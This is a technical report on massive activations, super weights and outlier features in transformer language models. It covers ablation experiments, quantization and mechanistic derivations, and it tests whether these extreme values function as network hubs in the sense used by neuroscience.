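# Massive activations, super weights and outlier features in language models, and whether they work as hubs

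## Hubs, connective cores and the parts of a transformer

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Training sets the values of its weights, which then stay fixed. Even a small current model has about a billion weights. When the model runs on a text, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. In many models, a handful of activations are thousands of times larger than the rest, always in the same few places. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave these values the name "massive activations".

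Later that year Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, traced such values back to single weights. In Llama-7B, a model of about seven billion weights that Meta released in 2023, they set one weight, which they call a super weight, to zero, and the model wrote gibberish. Zeroing 7,000 of the other largest weights, some of them larger than the super weight, lowered the model's accuracy by no more than a few percentage points. But *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that zeroing the largest weights of Google's Gemma-2-9B-it did no harm.

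These extreme values may be hubs, points through which the parts of the network influence one another, so that losing one cuts the parts off from each other. Neuroscientists have found hubs in brains. Murray Shanahan, then a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, used the term connective core for a linked set of them, which he thought let an animal bring everything it knew to bear on one situation. Alternatively, the extreme values may be by-products of how these networks rescale their numbers and how training adjusts the weights. The rest of the network may have come to depend on them even though nothing passes through them.

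### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-7B). A stack of layers, 32 in Llama-7B, then works on these vectors. Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, and neither block replaces the vector. Each computes a correction and adds it. Sun and colleagues write the rule as

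hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Fₗ(hₗ₋₁)

where hₗ is the hidden state after layer l, a table with one row for each token and one column for each coordinate of the vector, and Fₗ is whatever the layer's blocks compute. The running sum has a second name, the residual stream. A channel is one column of the table: channel 3,968 of the first token and channel 3,968 of the fiftieth are two entries in the same column.

Researchers say that a block reads from the residual stream and writes to it, meaning only that it takes the stream's vector as input and adds its output to that vector. Since blocks change the stream only by adding to it, a number that an early block adds stays there until a later block adds something that cancels it.

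The attention block is the only part of the network that moves information between tokens. It computes three shorter vectors from each token's vector, called the query, the key and the value. To update a token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with its own key and with the key of each earlier token, which gives one score per key. The softmax function turns these scores into positive fractions that sum to one, and the block adds up the value vectors in those proportions. A layer does this many times in parallel, in units called attention heads. Each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the first token is the only one available to all the others. Many models give the first token a large share of the attention regardless of its meaning, and a token that receives attention in this way is called an attention sink.

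The feed-forward block treats each token by itself. In the Llama family and many other recent models it has three weight matrices. The gate G and the up-projection U each map the token's vector x to a longer one, with 11,008 entries in Llama-7B. The block passes the gate's result through a smooth function s, which sends strongly negative numbers to roughly zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged, and then multiplies the two long vectors entry by entry. The down-projection D maps the product back to the width of the residual stream:

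output = D · (s(G·x) ⊙ (U·x))

with ⊙ for the entry-by-entry product. Each weight in D therefore joins one intermediate entry to one channel. The super weight of Llama-7B is one of about 45 million weights in the down-projection of an early layer, where it joins intermediate entry 7,003 to channel 3,968.

There is one more operation, and it matters more than its modest role suggests. Models of the Llama type rescale a token's vector before each block, an arrangement that engineers call pre-norm. The usual method is RMSNorm, short for root-mean-square normalization:

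RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ / √((x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²) / n)

Here xᵢ is the value in channel i, n is the number of channels, and gᵢ is a factor the model learns for each channel. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to keep it above zero.) Apart from the learned factors, every rescaled vector has the same length. The block receives the rescaled copy, and the stream keeps the original. All channels share the denominator, so one enormous entry shrinks the values the block receives from that token's other channels.

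### Measuring damage

The standard yardstick for a damaged model is perplexity. Run the model over a real text of N tokens, note the probability pᵢ that it gave to each token that actually came next, and compute

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 5 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing evenly among five tokens. On WikiText-2, a sample of Wikipedia articles, Yu and colleagues measured a perplexity of 5.67 for the intact Llama-7B and 1,211 for the same model without its super weight.

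Ablation means overwriting part of a network to see what breaks, and the replacement value determines what the experiment can show. Zero ablation uses zero, and mean ablation uses the part's average over many inputs. Suppose a layer computes y = Wx + b, where the bias b is the same for every input. Setting b to zero sends wrong numbers to everything downstream, possibly with disastrous results. Setting b to its average changes nothing, because b always equals its average. The layer needs b even though b carries no information about x, and zero ablation can show only that b is needed.

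Sun and colleagues applied both zero ablation and mean ablation to massive activations. They overwrote the values once, at the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the computation run as normal. They computed the means over 100 sequences of ordinary text, and for comparison they also zeroed an equal number of activations of typical size. Both methods can give misleading results. Zero may be a value that the later layers never received in training, in which case the damage partly reflects how unusual the zero is. Mean ablation can miss a dependence on variation that the sample of text lacks. For example, a value that changes only when the input is computer code would look constant in a test on encyclopedia articles.

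### Hubs and rich clubs

Network science describes a system as a set of nodes and the edges that join them. A hub is a node with an unusually important position in the network. Sporns (2013), in *Network attributes for segregation and integration in the human brain*, names three measures of importance that often agree. Degree is the number of connections a node has. Betweenness centrality counts the shortest paths between other nodes that pass through the node. The third measure is how widely a node's connections spread over the network's modules, which are groups of nodes with many links inside the group and few to the outside. These measures sometimes disagree. For example, the only bridge between two towns has a low degree because it connects to just two places, but high betweenness because every trip between the towns crosses it. Neuroscientists therefore distinguish connector hubs, which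 connect different modules, from provincial hubs, which are important within one module.

Some networks have hubs that connect mostly to ordinary nodes, and others have hubs that connect heavily to each other. The rich-club coefficient measures how far a network leans the second way. Rank the nodes by degree, keep the N nodes at or above some cut-off, count the E edges among them, and divide by the number of edges they could have:

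φ = 2E / (N(N − 1))

A high φ proves little by itself, because nodes with many connections would often be connected to each other in a randomly wired network too. It has to be compared with φ in random networks where each node keeps its number of connections. *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain*, a 2013 study of the pigeon, built 200 such networks and accepted a set of nodes as a rich club only where the real φ exceeded the value expected from the random networks. Sporns reports that, by the same kind of comparison, the human cortex has a rich club that includes parts of the superior parietal cortex, the precuneus, the cingulate cortex and the insula, and that many of the short paths across the cortex run through it.

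### Shanahan's connective core

Shanahan (2010), in *Embodiment and the Inner Life*, starts from global workspace theory, the psychologist Bernard Baars's proposal that a mind consists of many specialist processes that run in parallel and compete for influence over the whole system. To explain what wiring would allow this, Shanahan proposes a network of densely connected modules joined by connector hubs, so that any node can reach any other in a few hops. The connective core consists of the connector hubs and the links between them. He compares the hubs to major junctions and the links to motorways.

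Shanahan's *The Brain's Connective Core and its Role in Animal Cognition* (2012) defines the core as a small set of hub nodes that are central to the whole network and richly connected to each other, so that information and influence funnel into it and fan out again. One of the cases that prompted the article is Betty, a crow that bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. She apparently combined what she knew about bending things with what she knew about getting food with tools, though nothing had linked the two before. A brain that wired every process directly to every possible partner would need an impractical amount of cable. Linking every pair among a hundred processes takes 4,950 connections, while linking each process to a common core takes only a hundred.

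The article proposes three functions for the core. First, it broadcasts activity to most of the forebrain, directly or in a few hops, which activates whichever processes are relevant. Second, it lets any two processes influence each other without a direct connection. Third, it makes processes compete, because its capacity is limited. The coalition of processes that comes to drive the core shuts out its rivals, so one coherent state follows another. The anatomy is well supported by published wiring maps of human, macaque and cat brains, which all show such a core, and Shanahan adds the pigeon in *Brain Dynamics and Connectivity*. The three functions are a hypothesis.

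Sporns uses "rich club" and "connective core" for the same thing. Shanahan and Wildie (2012), in *Knotty-Centrality*, show that the two can differ. They draw a network of modules in which every path between outer modules passes through one central module, while no node in that module has an especially high degree. The network has a core and no rich club. To pick out such cores they define the knotty-centrality of a set of nodes as a product:

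KC = [E / (N(N − 1))] · B

N is the number of nodes in the set, E is the number of directed edges among them, and B is their combined share of the whole network's betweenness. The first factor measures density and the second measures centrality, so a set that lacks either scores zero. The definition also excludes single-node sets, so one node cannot be a core, however central it is.

In their example, the western United States power grid, the core consists of four of the 4,941 nodes. These four have between four and seven connections each, and none belongs to the grid's rich club. Four of the six possible links among them exist, and together they account for about 4.7 per cent of all betweenness, though they make up less than a tenth of a per cent of the nodes. The product of these two fractions, the share of possible links and the share of betweenness, is about 0.03 on a scale that runs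 to 1. This is small in absolute terms but not relative to random networks of the same size and degrees, which is the comparison that matters.

A core's topology does not determine what flows through it. In his 2010 book, Shanahan borrows the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's formula that information is "a difference that makes a difference". For Shanahan, process A passes information to process B if A can send B a variety of signals and B's response depends on which one it receives. The signals need not have a meaning, and A need not send the same signal to every process. But a signal that never changes carries no information, even if it has an enormous effect on B.

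### Four tests

If we apply these ideas to a transformer, it is not obvious what the nodes are. For the brain, Shanahan takes a node to be a process at the lowest level that still helps to explain anything, somewhere above a single neuron and below a whole region. Attention heads and feed-forward blocks are plausible counterparts. A super weight is a connection, so it would be an edge rather than a node. The possible hubs are the things it feeds, which could be the channel it writes to, the token where the massive activation occurs, or the single activation at that token and channel.

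Counting edges cannot identify hubs among the channels of the residual stream, because every block has access to every channel and so all channels have the same degree. Channels can still differ in how strongly they influence the blocks and how strongly the blocks influence them. Shanahan makes a similar point about the brain, where a fibre tract between two regions does not guarantee that influence passes along it.

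His definitions concern brains, and he wrote no checklist. The four tests below are this report's interpretation of those definitions for the extreme values in language models. Nobody has calibrated the tests on a transformer whose hubs were already known.

1. Many parts write to the unit, and many parts read from it. This is the funnel and the fan, and both are necessary. The way to check is to change the output of one block at a time and see whether the unit moves, then to change the unit and see which later blocks respond. If a single block sets the unit's value and all the later ones merely receive it, the unit has a fan and no funnel.

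2. The candidate units have dense links to one another. Two channels have no wire between them, so a link has to mean that a change in one alters the other at a later layer. The links must also be denser than those among comparable channels, for the reason that rich-club studies use random networks. A lone unit fails by definition. This is a real constraint, because most of the models that Yu and colleagues examined have three super weights or fewer, and the most they found in any model is six.

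3. The unit's state varies with the text at hand, and later parts respond to the variation. These are Shanahan's two conditions for information. A brain study that measures flow in much the same spirit is Deco, Vidaurre and Kringelbach (2021), in *Revisiting the global workspace orchestrating the hierarchical organization of the human brain*. They used recordings from 1,003 people at rest and in seven tasks, and asked how much the past of one region helps to predict the future of another, beyond what the second region's own past already predicts. A region with constant activity would score zero as a source on this measure, because a constant predicts nothing.

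4. Removing the unit breaks the exchange between parts, and no constant can take its place. In computer models of the brain, Sporns reports, damage to hubs consistently disrupts the coordination between regions, and Deco and colleagues likewise checked their candidates by lesioning them in a simulated brain. General collapse is weaker evidence than that. A traditional telephone line carries a steady supply of about 48 volts, and every call fails without it, yet the steady voltage conveys no one's words. Mean ablation separates the two cases: if the unit's average does as well as the unit itself, the network was relying on the supply.

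Neither Sporns nor Shanahan asks whether a constant could replace a hub. That half of the last test comes from ablating neural networks, although it follows closely from the Bateson formula. If a unit's variation makes no difference, replacing the unit with its mean will not change the output, and the unit will also fail the information test. The two results are therefore not independent and should not count as separate evidence.

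The brain studies also disagree about the direction of flow. For Shanahan a core both gathers and broadcasts, whereas Deco and colleagues look for regions with the highest incoming flow and the lowest outgoing flow. The first test follows Shanahan, but has to adapt his account to transformers. The core and the other regions of a brain influence each other continuously, while influence in a transformer runs only from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier tokens to later ones, so whatever writes to a unit must come before whatever reads it. Shanahan also notes that a conversational agent built on a language model is dormant until a user provides input, while the brain is active even under anaesthesia.

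Competition for the core, in which one content wins at a time and one state follows another, has no separate test. It requires that rival contents can occupy the unit at different times, so it is impossible in a unit that cannot hold varying content.

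## Three kinds of extreme value and how they were found

Researchers have described three candidates for these tests, which are easy to confuse. An outlier feature is a channel with large values at many tokens. A massive activation is a single value, at one token and one channel, that is around a thousand or more times larger than a typical value. A super weight is a single weight whose removal ruins the model's output. If the hidden state is a table with a row for each token and a column for each channel, an outlier feature is a column and a massive activation is a cell. A super weight is an entry in one of the matrices used to compute that table.

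Researchers have found that removing any of the three can make a model collapse, but these results are less alike than they look. Emptying a column changes every token's vector, while emptying a cell changes only one token's, so evidence that a model depends on the column does not show that it depends on the cell.

### Outlier channels in BERT and its relatives

The first reports came from an older type of model. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a transformer that fills in masked words. It has the whole sentence available at once, so each token can draw on the tokens after it as well as those before it. It also normalizes after each block instead of before, and the rescaled vector becomes the residual stream that the next block receives. Its normalization is LayerNorm:

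yⱼ = γⱼ · (xⱼ − μ) / σ + βⱼ

Here xⱼ is the value in channel j, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's whole vector, and γⱼ and βⱼ are a scale and a bias that the model learns for channel j. All tokens share γ and β, so if either is far larger in one channel than in the others, that channel can have extreme values at nearly every token.

In *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020) ran film reviews and Quora questions through BERT and collected 3.68 million token vectors, each with 768 values. Channel 557 had the lowest value in 96.6 per cent of them. In RoBERTa, a later model of the same design, channel 588 had the highest value in every vector they collected, and channel 77 had the lowest in 88 per cent.

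Luo and colleagues attributed the outliers to BERT's positional embeddings, the learned vectors it adds to its input to represent each position in the sentence. The embedding for the first position already has its lowest value in channel 557, and they argued that LayerNorm, whose γ is also unusually large in that channel, then spreads the outlier to every token. To test this explanation, they trained two copies of RoBERTa from scratch on Wikipedia, one with positional embeddings and one without. The copy with them developed an outlier in channel 81, and the copy without them developed none. But the copy without them had hardly learned to model language, with a perplexity of 354 against 4.3 for the other, so the experiment cannot show whether the outliers were absent because the model had no information about position or because its training had failed.

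Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, removed outlier channels from the running network. They counted a channel as an outlier if, in at least half of the layers, its γ and its β in the final LayerNorm were both at least three standard deviations from the mean over all channels. (They had to loosen the rule for two of their six BERT-type models, to two standard deviations for RoBERTa and to a third of the layers for BERT-large.) In the 12-layer BERT-base, the rule picked out channels 308 and 381. Luo and colleagues had found a different channel in BERT-base, possibly because the teams used different copies of the model. Kovaleva and colleagues note that the copies from Google and Hugging Face have their outliers in different places, so an outlier's position seems to depend on chance in the training run.

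They set γ and β to zero for both channels in all 12 layers, which changes 48 weights, less than 0.0001 per cent of the model. The loss on masked words from Wikipedia rose from 2.30 to 4.53. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so perplexity rose from about 10 to about 93. When they zeroed the same number of weights in randomly chosen ordinary channels, the loss averaged 2.31 over 1,000 draws. The loss rose more in RoBERTa, from 1.99 to 7.85, which is a rise in perplexity from about 7 to about 2,600. Given a passage about the film *Ghostbusters* with some words masked, the modified RoBERTa described a blend of comedy, dinner and horror, where the intact model had correctly filled in "action" instead of "dinner".

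Size alone did not determine which weights mattered. Kovaleva and colleagues also zeroed the 24 largest LayerNorm biases in BERT-base, wherever they were, along with the matching scales. This again removed 48 weights, but the loss rose only to 3.42. Zeroing the two outlier channels did more damage, apparently because their weights were extreme in the same place in layer after layer. Zeroing those channels in the last layer alone did not disrupt the model, but the loss grew as the removal extended to earlier layers.

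Kovaleva and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a particular task, could make up for the loss of the two channels. When they removed the channels after fine-tuning, BERT lost 44.1 points on a test of sentence similarity and 32.3 on a test of grammatical judgement. When they removed them before fine-tuning, it lost no more than 2.9 points on any of nine test sets. The dependence was therefore specific to how this network had settled during training, and a little more training could undo most of it. The recovery is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because even a BERT with random weights can learn these tasks fairly well.

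GPT-2, the only model in the study that normalizes before each block, seemed more robust. Removing its most damaging channel raised the loss from 3.0 to 3.2, but removing six channels multiplied the perplexity by more than 300.

### Loud channels that do little

Luo and colleagues had also set the outlier channels to zero, but found that this did almost no harm. BERT's accuracy on a film-review test fell from 85.9 to 85.4 per cent, and RoBERTa's rose slightly. They zeroed the channels in vectors already copied out of the network, then trained a small classifier on the edited copies, so the network's own computation was unaffected. Together, the two results suggest that the outlier channels matter a great deal to the network's later layers but hold very little information useful for classifying film reviews.

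A related problem had been confusing people who study what these vectors represent. A common way to compare two token vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (|u| · |v|)

Cosine similarity is a sum over channels, so each channel's contribution can be computed. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured these contributions for 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. Between one and five channels dominated the similarity in every model. In XLNet's next-to-last layer, a single channel accounted for more than 99 per cent of the average similarity. In the last layer, that channel had a mean value of 180, while the other channels averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

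They then tested whether the channels that dominated the cosine also had the most effect on the models' predictions. They zeroed each channel in turn, in one layer at a time, and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. The channels that dominated the cosine did not dominate the predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer. The apparent conflict with *BERT Busters* may come from the choice of layers. Timkey and van Schijndel studied only the last four, and *BERT Busters* itself found that removing channels from only the last layer has little effect. A channel may matter a great deal in the middle of a network but very little near the end, where few blocks are left to use it.

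The early papers disagree on whether outlier values vary much between vectors, which matters for the information test. Luo and colleagues write that they vary little, whereas Timkey and van Schijndel report disproportionately high variance. The second claim has better support. When Timkey and van Schijndel dropped a single channel from the eleventh layer of BERT and recomputed all the similarities, the new values explained less than 5 per cent of the variation in the old ones. A channel with a constant value could not have had that effect. These channels, which they call rogue dimensions, tracked simple properties of the input, namely a token's absolute position and whether it was punctuation.

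### LLM.int8() and the definition of an outlier feature

Outlier channels became an engineering problem when people tried to fit much larger models onto ordinary hardware. Storing a model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory it needs. The simplest method divides each number by the largest absolute value in its group, multiplies by 127 and rounds to the nearest integer. If one extreme value makes that maximum 60, neighbouring integers stand for numbers about 0.47 apart, and every value between about −0.24 and 0.24 becomes zero, which can include most of the ordinary values.

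In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) gave the definition of an outlier feature that later work uses. A channel is an outlier feature if it has values of magnitude 6 or more in at least 25 per cent of the model's layers and at no fewer than 6 per cent of token positions. These thresholds are practical, and nothing suggests that a channel reaching 5.9 differs in kind from one reaching 6. They chose 6 because treating every channel with larger values separately was enough to stop the loss of quality from 8-bit storage. They chose 25 per cent so that the rule would find exactly one outlier in their smallest model, which has 125 million weights.

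In a model with 6.7 billion weights, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values across all layers, all in the same six channels. No model up to 13 billion weights had more than seven such channels. Between 6 and 6.7 billion weights, the share of layers with outliers rose from 65 to 100 per cent and the share of token positions with outliers from 35 to 75 per cent, which Dettmers and colleagues call a phase shift. But the rise was smooth when they plotted the data against each model's perplexity instead of its size. They concluded that how well a model predicts text matters more than its size, and they cite other work that connects outliers to the frequency of tokens in the training text.

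In the first part of their removal experiment, they zeroed the outlier channels just before the attention block computes its queries, keys and values. They did this one layer at a time, restoring the normal values before the next layer so that errors could not accumulate. On average, the largest share of attention that a token gave to any other fell from about 40 per cent to about 20. In the second part, they let the errors spread through the whole model, and perplexity rose by 600 to 1,000 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent when they zeroed seven random channels instead.

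That is strong evidence that the models depend on these channels, but it does not show what the models use them for. Dettmers and colleagues also found that almost all outliers in a given channel have the same sign, so the channel's average is far from zero. Zero ablation is least informative in such a case, and the random control does not help, because zeroing an ordinary channel is a much smaller change.

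They solved this by keeping 16 bits for the handful of outlier channels and using 8 bits for the other 99.9 per cent. With plain 8-bit storage, the perplexity of their 13-billion-weight model rose from 12.45 to 19.08, which made it worse than the 6.7-billion-weight model. Keeping the outlier channels at 16 bits brought the perplexity back to 12.45.

### Single values: massive activations

Sun and colleagues looked at individual activations, whereas the earlier work looked at channels. They count an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least, or around, 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same hidden state. They describe this definition as loose. The table gives the two largest values they measured in one hidden state of each of three models: Mistral AI's Mixtral and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA2.

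| Model | Two largest values | Median | Channels | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 and 1,547 | 0.2 | 1,415 and 2,533 | the first token, and the first full stop or line break |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 and 781 | 0.4 | 2,100 and 4,743 | the first token |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 and 5,296 | 0.3 | 2,070 and 3,398 | the first token, punctuation, and some words such as "and" and "of" |

A hidden state of LLaMA2-7B for a short sentence has about 40,000 values, and at most four of them are massive. The fifth largest in the measured state was 156.9, which is over 100 but only about 800 times the median, so the boundary in this model is a matter of judgement. The boundary is clear in LLaMA2-13B, where the third largest value was only 51. LLaMA2-70B, the largest model in the family, has values above 15,000.

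Massive activations occur in the same channels for every input, but the tokens where they occur depend on the model. Sun and colleagues sort models into three groups. In LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2, massive activations occur only at the first token. In LLaMA2-7B, they also occur at the first full stop or line break. Mixtral, LLaMA2-70B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2 are among the models that have them at several kinds of punctuation and at words with little meaning, mostly early in the text. Sun and colleagues suggest that a token such as a full stop is a good place to keep a special value because overwriting its vector loses little information. The first token has the added advantage that every later token can attend to it. This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the fact.

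The values typically appear suddenly in an early layer and shrink near the end. In LLaMA2-7B they are absent from the first layer, appear in full at the output of the second, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and then shrink in the last two layers. In LLaMA2-13B they appear at layer 4.

Sun and colleagues checked whether massive activations were the same as outlier features. They applied the definition from *LLM.int8()* to LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, and required a channel to meet it on more than 90 of 100 sequences of text. They found 10 outlier features in the smaller model and 25 in the larger, and none of these was a channel with massive activations.

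A channel with a value of 2,622 can fail a test with a threshold of 6 because the test also requires large values at 6 per cent of tokens. In a text of 4,096 tokens that is about 246, and the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B occur at one or two. The check therefore shows that channels 1,415 and 2,533 are fairly ordinary at the other tokens, though they could have had large values there too. By contrast, XLNet's most extreme channel averages 180 over all tokens. Massive activations and outlier features thus differ in how many tokens have large values, and size alone does not distinguish them. Sun and colleagues ran the check on only two closely related models, both with massive activations at very few tokens. In a model such as Mixtral, which has them at commas and at "and", one channel might meet both definitions.

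Outlier features and massive activations could act as hubs in different ways. An outlier feature is present at most tokens, so it could in principle hold a different value at each and take part in processing all of them. A massive activation at the first token can influence other tokens only through attention.

A weight can be confirmed as a super weight only by removing it and seeing whether the model's output collapses. There is no numerical threshold, and size is a poor guide, since large weights were removed from Gemma-2-9B-it without harm. Kovaleva and colleagues also zeroed a very small number of weights, but these were of a different kind. Each γ and β in BERT acts on one channel at every token, so zeroing them removes an outlier feature, whereas the super weight of Llama-7B produces a large value in one channel at one token.

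### How common the values are in current models

Nearly all of this work concerns models from 2024 or earlier. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 24 newer models from eight families on the same 5,000 texts, about 19.5 million tokens of mathematics, code, web pages, books and writing in several languages. They recorded the largest values in every layer, in the residual stream and the outputs of the separate blocks. To check that a few unusual texts did not produce the maxima, they repeated the measurement on random subsets of the texts for four models, and the results stayed within the same order of magnitude.

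Twenty of the 24 models have massive activations by the thresholds of 100 for a value's size and 1,000 for its ratio to the median. Chen and colleagues changed the test slightly by taking the median over the value's own token vector instead of the whole hidden state. This can affect the result, because a token with one extreme value may also be unusual in its other channels. Alibaba's small model Qwen2.5-1.5B has a peak of 7,968 but misses the ratio threshold, because the median at that token is 13.9 and the ratio is only 574.

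The count of 20 is a little uncertain. For two of the models that pass, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3.5-27B, the peak and median that Chen and colleagues report give ratios of about 59 and 742, both below the threshold. These figures describe one representative location, so another token in the same model may well qualify. Without these two models the count would be 18, and massive activations would still be the norm.

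The largest value is 122 in Qwen3.5-0.8B and 696,320 in Google's Gemma-3-27B-it. Within a family, the largest value is usually higher in bigger models, but across families model size is a poor predictor. Newer models do not have consistently larger or smaller values. In Alibaba's models, the largest value grew from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 and then dropped sharply in Qwen3.5, while in Google's it grew from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3.

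Mixture-of-experts models have much lower peaks than ordinary models. A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative feed-forward blocks in each layer and sends each token through only a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model of this kind, peaks at 1,512, while Qwen3-32B, an ordinary model of about the same size, peaks at 35,328. A similar pair from the Qwen3.5 family differs by a factor of 14. Chen and colleagues had only these two pairs to compare, and the models in a pair may also differ in how Alibaba trained them, so they do not claim that the architecture causes the gap.

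In 22 of the 24 models, the overall maximum is in the residual stream, which supports the focus on the stream. But not all the models follow the pattern that Sun and colleagues described. In the Qwen2.5 models and in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the peak jumps in an early or middle layer and stays high. In Gemma and Qwen3.5, it grows gradually with depth and often reaches its maximum near the end. This matters for the first test for a hub, because a value that reaches its full size only in the last layers has few blocks left to influence.

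*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies models that use ordinary attention, which the paper calls full attention, in only some of their layers. The computation that full attention requires grows with the square of the length of the text. Linear attention requires less because it replaces the comparisons between tokens with a running summary of fixed size, but it loses detail. Several recent families, among them Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear, combine the two. Su, Sun and colleagues followed the token that draws the most attention through such models and recorded its largest value at each layer.

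The value peaked just before each full-attention layer and fell afterwards. In research models with one full-attention layer in twelve, built with five different kinds of linear attention, the peak came in the layer before full attention in at least 99.4 per cent of cases. As full attention becomes more frequent, the spikes merge. In one design with 1.3 billion weights, the value between spikes averaged 18 per cent of its peak when one layer in twelve used full attention, and 78 per cent when one in three did. With full attention in every layer, the spikes form the long plateau that Sun and colleagues saw in LLaMA2.

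Su and colleagues found the same pattern in 12 publicly released models with between 1.2 and 397 billion weights. These can't be added directly to the 20 models in the survey by Chen and colleagues, because Su and colleagues tracked the largest value whatever its size and did not apply the thresholds of 100 and 1,000. Both studies include Qwen3.5, and together they suggest that its peaks are so low because its full-attention layers multiply their output by a learned gate. When Su and colleagues added such gates to their own small models, the spikes shrank considerably but did not disappear.

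They also trained small models with a single full-attention layer placed early, in the middle or late, and the spike moved with that layer each time. They then traced one channel step by step in a model with full attention at layer 12. Layer 11 added the large value, the token drew a disproportionate share of the attention in layer 12, and an update of the opposite sign there then cancelled most of the value. In this model at least, the extreme value was mostly confined to a single attention layer, a much narrower role than Shanahan gives to a hub.

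## How one weight produces a massive activation

An extreme value lasts for about one attention layer in the hybrid models that Su and colleagues studied, but for most of the network in an ordinary Llama-type model. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, tracked the three largest channels of the residual stream, block by block, through models of the Llama and Qwen families. The extreme values appear at one or two early blocks, which Sun and colleagues call step-up blocks. The values then stay level because each block in the middle of the network typically adds only a hundredth to a thousandth as much to those channels. Near the end, one or more step-down blocks add values of the same size and opposite sign, which cancel the extreme values.

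The papers can seem to disagree about where massive activations arise because they number the locations differently. For LLaMA2-7B, they all mean the feed-forward block of the second layer. Sun, Chen and colleagues count layers from 1, so they report that the values first appear at layer 2. Yu and colleagues count from 0, as the standard software does, and list the model's super weight under layer 1. Sun, Canziani and colleagues count blocks from 1, with two blocks per layer, and call the location block 4. With layers counted from 1, the attention block of layer n is block 2n − 1 and the feed-forward block is block 2n. The table gives the results for six models, also with layers counted from 1. The entries are feed-forward blocks unless marked.

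| Model | Layers | Step-up | Step-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 40 | 4 | 39, 40 (attention) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 4, 5 | 27, 28 (attention) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 5 | 45, 46, 47, 48 (attention) |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 7 | 35, 36 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 7 | 40 (attention) |

In five of the six models, a single block creates the value, and the blocks between step-up and step-down barely change it. This counts against the value passing the first hub test, which requires many writers as well as many readers.

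### A block that squares its input

The step-up block can make a huge number out of moderate ones because it multiplies two numbers that both grow with its input. Write x for the token's rescaled vector as it enters the block, Gᵢ and Uᵢ for row i of the gate and of the up-projection, and Dₖᵢ for the weight that joins intermediate entry i to channel k. The output in channel k is

outputₖ = Σᵢ Dₖᵢ · s(Gᵢ·x) · (Uᵢ·x)

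The smooth function is s(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns 5 into 4.97 and −5 into −0.03. Sun, Canziani and colleagues compared the gate's values before and after s for 1,024 sentences in LLaMA2-7B, and found that for spike tokens neither the direction nor the length of the vector changed much. They therefore drop s:

outputₖ ≈ Σᵢ Dₖᵢ (Gᵢ·x)(Uᵢ·x) = xᵀMₖx, with Mₖ = Σᵢ Dₖᵢ GᵢᵀUᵢ

Mₖ is a square matrix with one number for each pair of input channels. The expression is quadratic, so doubling x quadruples the output. Across all channels and feed-forward blocks of LLaMA2-7B, the spike channels had by far the largest matrices by overall size, and they had them only in the step-up and step-down blocks.

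The next step finds the input that sets the amplifier off. Since xᵀMₖx is a single number, it equals its own transpose, xᵀMₖᵀx, and replacing Mₖ by the symmetric average Sₖ = (Mₖ + Mₖᵀ)/2 changes nothing. A symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions e₁, e₂, … of length 1, its eigenvectors, each with its own gain λ, its eigenvalue:

xᵀSₖx = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

In an ordinary channel no gain stands out. In a spike channel one gain exceeds the others by orders of magnitude, which leaves outputₖ ≈ λ(e·x)². The dot product e·x is the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle θ between the vectors. The eigenvector has length 1, and RMSNorm gives x the length √d, where d is the number of channels. Hence

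outputₖ ≈ λ · (√d · cos θ)² = λ · d · cos²θ

The preprint prints this last step as λ · √d · cos θ, omitting the square on √d · cos θ. With 4,096 channels and cos θ = 0.5, the correct expression gives 1,024λ and the printed one gives 32λ. The correct form supports the argument better because it means the block separates spike tokens from the rest more sharply. A token with a cosine of 0.5 gets 25 times the output of a token with a cosine of 0.1, compared with five times under the printed formula.

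The length is exactly √d only because Sun, Canziani and colleagues count RMSNorm's learned factors as part of the weight matrices that come after it. If the factors are kept in RMSNorm, they make some tokens' vectors longer than others. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, measured this in Qwen3-4B, where the massive activation appears at layer 7. In earlier layers, the first token's rescaled vector was about as long as the other tokens' vectors. At layer 7 it was much longer, because its values lay mostly in channels with large learned factors. So some of the amplification happens just before the feed-forward block, although Shi and colleagues attribute most of it to the block itself.

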